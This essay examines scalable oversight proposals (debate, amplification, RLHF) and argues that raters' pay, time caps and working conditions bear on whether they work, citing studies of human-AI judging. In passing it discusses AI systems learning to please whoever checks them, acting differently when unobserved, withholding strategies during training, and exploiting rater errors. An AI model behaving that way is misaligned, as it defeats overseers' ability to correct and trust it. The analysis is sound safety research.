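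Suppose nine out of ten people wrongly believe a certain medicine is safe for infants, and one branch of the argument is settled by asking them. Neither expanding every other branch nor choosing branches more cleverly would correct this belief. The warning doesn't rule out debate formats that tolerate some bias, but Irving still calls the problem a big one.

Irving worries in particular about supervising AI systems that do safety research, which many organizations plan to do with these methods. He remarks that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". The judges of such research might be the developer's own scientists rather than low-paid raters. Even with good salaries, relevant doctorates and a sincere wish to get the answer right, they could approve a flawed safety scheme because they hope it will work.

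They might also count the same evidence several times. Suppose an unsafe system would pass any one of ten safety tests half the time. If the tests are independent, it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. If they all share one blind spot, it might pass all ten half the time, and a scientist who thought they were independent would be far too confident that the system was safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate and recursive reward modeling may fail in their existing forms because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

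### Christiano's reply about contractors

Joe Collman raised the problem of motive with Christiano in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer thread from 2021. He worried that any human overseer will care about some things more than the assigned task, and that we should expect the overseer's answers to serve those things when they conflict with the task.

Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He replied that the overseer is a process that a developer runs, not a person cut off from the world. It resembled the workflow of the time, in which contractors and the model's designers discussed the labels, what values they might reflect, and the cases where people disagreed. The developer would also collect judgments on the kinds of question that matter, so it wouldn't be relying on the overseer's behavior in strange new situations. If a model's outputs began to tempt or pressure the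 contractors, the developer would flag that model and coach the contractors.

This fairly describes OpenAI's summary project, which came out of the team Christiano had led. It doesn't fit Katya's work for an unnamed client, or the work of GlobalLogic's content moderators, whom the company discouraged from asking one another questions. Treating the overseer as a process is sensible, but the process then includes the time cap, the reviewer's quota and the secrecy about the client, so Christiano's reply makes raters' working conditions more relevant to the proposals.

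He also said that the overseer makes few value judgments, because contractors mainly help build a process that responds properly to evidence, and this process makes most of them. That may be true of a contractor who checks one step in a calculation. It fits less well with the transit example from 2018, where the AI system is meant to learn how the expert weighs cost against usefulness.

Christiano conceded that contractors will sometimes do sloppy work if nobody can monitor them, and that their errors could easily be worse than random. But he saw a large gap between such errors and a system that works against the people it serves, and most of the errors he could imagine didn't seem to lead to such a system.

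That seems right as a prediction about motives. A rater who rushes through a comparison of two tax answers probably won't produce an AI system with hostile plans. But a system can do harm without hostility, such as by confidently telling a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. A developer that has to prove its system safe also can't count on most errors being harmless. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much damage as a hostile and highly capable system could cause, because they have no good way to tell where human judgment fails or what would follow. On that assumption, sloppy ratings matter even if the raters' mistakes are innocent, because a hostile system could exploit them.

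### Learning the wish to keep a job

Collman remained uneasy after the reply. A developer who wants to teach a model something instead shows it the output of people trying to convey that thing. He worried less about the bias in their answers than about what a model could infer from the pattern of the bias. He argued that if some of these people would like to say something more useful but give the expected answer "in order not to get thrown off the project", then part of the overseer is deceptive, and learning from it seems unsafe.

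Suppose a user asks how to word a resignation letter and mentions in passing that nothing matters anymore. A rater thinks the better answer would gently ask about that remark, but her reviewer marks down anything that strays from the request, so she chooses the answer that only supplies the wording. From thousands of choices like this, a model could learn that users want direct answers, or it could learn to produce whatever satisfies the person checking. These two lessons lead to different behavior only when the model can tell that nobody will check. Collman pointed out that the content of a question can sometimes reveal something about who is asking.

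Nobody appears to have tested whether a language model picks up a motive in this way, and Collman thought it very possible that his worry would disappear under closer scrutiny. A choice between A and B also reveals little about why a rater made it, though written work reveals more. Collman argued that when people can respond in their own words, every decision involves a hidden value judgment. Professionals now produce example answers and rubrics this way. If his worry is justified, the shift from clicks to written criteria gives a model more to learn from, including what the writers believed would get them paid.

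### Were today's raters ever meant to be the overseer?

A defender of the proposals can say that they describe how to supervise future systems, when the stakes will justify far more care than anyone spends on a chatbot's tone. A developer that wanted careful judges could pay for them. Irving and Askell imagined tens of millions of short judging sessions. Ten million 15-minute sessions would take 2.5 million hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $250 million, or about 40% of what Mercor took in during the first half of 2026.

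The company is less certain to know how to find and manage them, because it would probably begin with the vendors, contracts and checks it already has. The most detailed plan for future use also covers less than the reply suggests. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm, such as a research agent in a data center with no outside connection that the company resets after each run. If a single action by an agent could be disastrous, they say the argument would need further guarantees that are much harder to defend.

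In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also explains why he worked on human feedback even though he always expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly to prove unworkable, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in what might go wrong afterward. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study its failures and build the fixes. Debate and recursive reward modeling use the same techniques, including a reward learned from an overseer whose time is expensive.

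On this account, a hurried rater is an early, weak version of the overseer. This is useful because researchers can train a model on weak judgments, have stronger judges check the results, and learn how models come to mislead people. Some critics reply that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security by hiding problems behind polite behavior. Christiano doubts this because he thinks that without RLHF, developers would have hidden most of the same problems with cruder fixes.

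The reply explains why the raters of 2026 don't determine whether the proposals can work. But this reason for taking the first step holds only if the later steps are possible. Christiano acknowledges that if the entire approach were impractical, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF wouldn't be real. He says the disagreement is about how far beyond human ability the difficulties begin, how likely AI systems are to become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, and whether fundamental improvements to RLHF are feasible. He doesn't list raters' pay and hours, though they are relevant to the last point.

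### Unproven, false or incomplete?

The criticism could support three conclusions. The best supported is that today's models lack the guarantee the proposals are meant to provide. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch. A developer could change this by publishing such an argument for a particular model, with measurements of how often the judges err on the questions where the model is most likely to mislead them.

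The conditions raters work under don't show that the proposals are false. Debate could fail with careless judges and still work with careful ones. To refute debate or amplification, a critic would have to show that it fails even with judges who have time, knowledge and good intentions.

Some evidence does point that way, but it comes from experiments on judging rather than from raters' working conditions. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier work that had seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They found that the human evaluators probably owed part of their success to knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Buhl and colleagues note that debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges didn't, but that this benefit hasn't carried over to cases where both had roughly the same knowledge.

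Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader objection to Christiano's plan in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He thought that Christiano's answer to each difficulty made some other difficulty worse, and he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work. Rating work has similar trade-offs. Longer sessions mean fewer judgments for the same money, and stricter audits encourage raters to predict the reviewer's judgment. But failing to see a workable combination doesn't prove that none exists, and a single successful demonstration would answer the objection.

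There is good evidence for the remaining conclusion, that the proposals are incomplete. They need judges who won't all err in the same direction, but they don't explain how an organization would recruit, pay and check such people. Good human input is one unsolved part of Buhl and colleagues' case. Even with ideal raters, they would still need assurance that the AI system hasn't avoided trying certain strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced, and that a debater can't win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find.

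Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show how much the proposals leave out. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from Anthropic, proposes testing oversight methods on tasks that human specialists can do but that unaided people and current AI systems can't. A developer could give such tasks to its vendors' ordinary raters, with their usual pay and time caps, and let them judge with the help of a debate. If their verdicts matched the specialists', the proposals would need to add little about working conditions. If the verdicts matched only when raters had an hour and a flat wage, the proposals would need to specify those conditions as well as the rules of the debate.

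The test would have to be large. Irving thinks experiments on oversight since the original debate work have mostly been too weak to detect arguments with hidden flaws, so a reassuring result from a few dozen raters wouldn't settle much.

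## What would bring raters closer to the assumed overseer?

The most obvious remedy for hurried ratings is to pay for more time. Suppose a developer wants one million comparisons and pays raters $30 an hour. The table gives the total wages at three rating speeds. Its last column assumes 40-hour weeks and a six-week schedule, like that of the smaller contracts Lambert describes.

| Time per comparison | Hours of work | Wages | Full-time raters needed for six weeks |
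|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50,000 | $1.5 million | About 210 |
| 10 minutes | 167,000 | $5 million | About 700 |
| 1 hour | 1,000,000 | $30 million | About 4,200 |

An hour per comparison adds up to about 500 person-years. The vendor's share, training and management would cost extra.

Developers don't seem to publish what they spend on human data. But Mercor reportedly pays its contractors more than $2 million a day, so $30 million is about two weeks of its payments. A large developer could probably afford $30 million for a dataset it cared about, while half a million dollars would buy fewer than 17,000 hour-long comparisons.

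A rich developer is probably limited less by money than by how many qualified people it can get at short notice. If the comparisons require professionals at $150 an hour, the wages rise to $150 million, and the developer has to find about 4,200 professionals who are free for six weeks. Mercor has only some 30,000 people at work in a given week, spread over many fields. A longer schedule would reduce the number needed, but the comparisons would go out of date as the language model changed.

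### More time and hourly pay

Hourly pay without a cap removes a reason to rush and lets raters choose how to divide their time. UK AISI asks in its cognitive science agenda whether they can divide it well. The agenda cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is so hard that more thought won't help. It also leaves open whether longer reflection improves labels enough to make up for collecting fewer.

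Giving raters plenty of time doesn't guarantee good judgments. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from OpenAI's ChatGPT rating pool review ChatGPT-written code in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. AI critics still caught substantially more of the hidden bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to reviewers making too few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. An extra hour might have produced longer reviews, but it would have helped reviewers fill gaps in their knowledge only if they had noticed those gaps.

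There is little direct evidence on the effect of pay. Recchia and colleagues told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect on accuracy. But nobody earned the bonus, which depended on whether GPT-3.5, after reading a participant's conversations, could imitate that person's way of asking questions and do at least ten percentage points better on other questions. A rater deciding whether to work carefully or rush faces a much simpler incentive.

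### Permission to pass a task on

A rater who doesn't understand a question could decline it or hand it to someone who does. OpenAI let its code reviewers decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, typically because the task was broken or not in English. They kept the tasks that required knowledge they lacked. Some may not have realized they lacked it, so permission to decline may not be enough.

Scoring also affects whether raters admit doubt. In a Google DeepMind project on fact-checking, raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid it and the analysis counted it as wrong. If a vendor audited its raters this way, an unsure rater would score better by guessing. A vendor that wants raters to report doubts honestly has to pay them for the time they spend before reporting one and have someone else ready to take the task.

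Escalation could be fairly cheap. If each of the million comparisons gets three minutes and each of the hardest tenth then gets another hour, the work takes 150,000 hours and costs $4.5 million. The developer still needs a way to find the hardest tenth.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used an AI system's confidence for this. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each with a trusted label of accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Raters from Prolific, who took less than two and a half minutes per sentence, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

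But on the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 and the AI system's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people judging only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked about as well as any other on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

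A follow-up on a wider range of tasks was less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, from tasks that included spotting deceptive AI systems and unsafe plans. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

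None of the methods the researchers tried came close on average. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, the combined answers were 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. A rule based on the AI system's confidence also has a weakness, because people never see the errors the system makes with high confidence.

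### Fewer labels, checked more carefully

For $1.5 million, the developer in the illustration could instead pay for one rater to spend an hour on each of 50,000 comparisons, or for 20 raters to spend three minutes each on every comparison. Pooling several quick opinions can work, and it accounts for the rise from 75.1% to 80.6% among Jain and colleagues' raters, with about five or six ratings per sentence. It won't help where most raters make the same mistake.

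The developer could also plant errors, so that it knows the right answer in advance. Most of the training data for CriticGPT, OpenAI's AI critic, came from contractors who inserted a subtle bug into a program, described it, and ranked critiques of that program. Because they knew about the bug, they could see whether a critique had missed it. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without this data, the critics did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to. However, planted bugs aren't typical of a model's own mistakes, and the method suits only tasks with clear errors.

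Rechecking existing labels can also help. OpenAI ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much critiques help reviewers, because the critic also selected which answers the contractors reviewed. But for a developer with a limited budget, choosing which labels to recheck may be the most useful thing a critic can do.

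It is still unclear how a smaller, better dataset affects the finished model. OpenAI's researchers said the ideal test would compare models trained on labels collected with and without critiques, but they considered it too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases, which could make training worse.

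### Finding and training good judges

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train unusually good judges. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants four reasoning tests to see whether the results predicted their accuracy as judges. Accuracy correlated weakly with skill at handling numbers (0.25) and even more weakly with skill at formal logic (0.15), and neither test predicted accuracy once the analysis controlled for other factors. But each person had judged only four questions, so a real difference in ability would have been hard to detect.

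There is better evidence that practice helps. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after several rounds of fact-checking, individual accuracy without AI help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers attribute the gain to practice, but some of it may have come from taking longer. Raters completed 13 ratings an hour in the last round, down from 25, although the lower figure includes groups who also had AI output to read.

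Either explanation is a reason to keep people on a project. A rater like Katya, whose project stopped after two days, has no chance to improve at it.

### Should raters see the AI system's verdict?

A language model can also help raters while they decide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may defer to it. How much raters defer depends on what they see.

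OpenAI put CriticGPT's comments into the contractors' form and let them keep, edit or delete each one. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and they included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. They weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing invented bugs.

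Jain and colleagues gave ten groups different parts of their AI fact-checker's output to test what raters should be shown. On the 280 hard sentences, raters who saw none of the output were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only its search results and selected quotations. The quotations improved accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI system's verdict, which these raters didn't see, was correct, and didn't lower accuracy when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

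Combining the AI system's confident verdicts with those of raters who saw the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. Practice may explain some of this two-point gain, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the evidence group included people who had taken part before. In the last round, combining the system's confident verdicts with those of unaided raters gave an accuracy of 90.3%. In that round, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing everything, including the system's verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate.

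Shi and colleagues tried two other kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was sure of, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters caught fewer of the models' mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the three answers. On items Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with the partly completed task. Help that slowed raters down didn't reliably make them more accurate either. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, which left raters little to do.

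Recchia and colleagues let people question the model, GPT-3.5. Participants answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then talked with the model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading them made no significant difference overall, although this group did better on questions where the model was wrong.

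The table compares accuracy in the three projects that measured people and an AI system on the same questions.

| Project and kind of help | AI alone | People alone | People with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only, hard sentences | 60.5% | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, three answers from Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, parts filled in by Gemini | 63.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
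| Recchia and colleagues, conversation with GPT-3.5 | 75% | 55% | 71% |

The participants in the last row did better with GPT-3.5 than without it, but they would have done better still by accepting every answer it gave, which a comparison with their unaided scores alone would not show. Still, participants got the right answer in 72 cases where the model's first answer was wrong, and in 40 of these they had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

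Letting people do their own research doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a second experiment, participants went online to check long answers from GPT-4, and some had research guidance from GPT-4 itself. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to simple methods, not to scalable oversight in general. Jain and colleagues' result also depended on an AI system that found real quotations, and on raters who hadn't yet learned to do without it.

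### Research on the judges themselves

These experiments address some of the questions about human judges in the UK AI Security Institute's agenda. Others include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether discussion before rating helps, which questions to an AI system best reveal its errors, and whether nonexperts can recognize an untrustworthy answer by its tone. Another concerns people who audit AI systems for rare sabotage, who will find it hard to stay attentive because nearly everything they see will be fine.

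Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Some of the same researchers ask what human feedback measures in a proposal for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Psychologists have known for decades that an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. Researchers have rarely tested these effects on people who judge open-ended text.

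The institute's Alignment Project funds some work in this area. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and lists cognitive science among the fields they cover. None of the three projects it describes studies human judges, and the grants don't seem to have produced any published results about judges yet. Shi and colleagues' project included a researcher from the institute but had other funding. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded more than £27 million, in grants of up to £1 million. The program has closed to applications, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

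A grant of that size could cover the wages for a direct comparison of three-minute and 30-minute ratings. Rating 20,000 pairs of answers both ways, about as many pairs as WebGPT used, would take 11,000 hours and cost $330,000 at $30 an hour. Training and testing a model on each set of ratings would cost more, but a developer could contribute that part.

### What would an outsider need to see?

System cards generally don't include enough information about raters to check a claim such as "experts oversaw the model's training on medical questions." The table lists what a developer would have to publish to make such a claim checkable.

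| Information | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|
| Number of raters, their vendors, qualifications and screening tests | Whether "experts" means physicians, and whether the tests selected people who agreed with the developer |
| Minutes per judgment, including the fastest tenth, and any time cap | Whether raters could have read both answers |
| Basis of pay, including waiting, training and rejected work | Whether careful raters earned less |
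| Guidelines, with the date of each change | Which verdicts the developer had decided in advance |
| Labels per item, and agreement corrected for chance on each type of task | Whether the labels are stable, and where raters disagree |
| Share of judgments skipped, passed on, overruled or thrown away | Whether raters could decline, and whose opinion prevailed |
| Any AI output that raters saw before deciding | Whether the human judgment was independent |

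Shi and colleagues found two errors in their own data that an outsider who saw only the final percentages would have missed. On one dataset, the unaided group mistakenly included older ratings, which gave it about seven ratings per question while the assisted groups had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so AI help looked harmful when the corrected data showed the opposite. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unaided ratings because of their formatting, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. This accounted for most of the assisted group's apparent advantage.

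Developers have reasons to hold some of this back. Golden questions would be useless once published, detailed guidelines can help people get around a model's safeguards, and individual ratings might reveal who made them. But developers can publish aggregate figures for time, pay and agreement for each kind of task, and an independent auditor could read the guidelines in confidence and have a sample of the comparisons judged again. In 2024, OpenAI published its code reviewers' median time, experience and rate of declined tasks without naming anyone.

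Existing rules and templates cover only part of this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used but voluntary template by Gebru and colleagues, includes questions about who collected the data and how much they were paid. Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained and selected their training data, but they only have to show this to regulators on request, not publish it. AB 2013, a California law passed in 2024, requires a public summary with the approximate number of data points and, for labeled datasets, the types of label. A developer could comply with both laws without revealing how much time its raters had.
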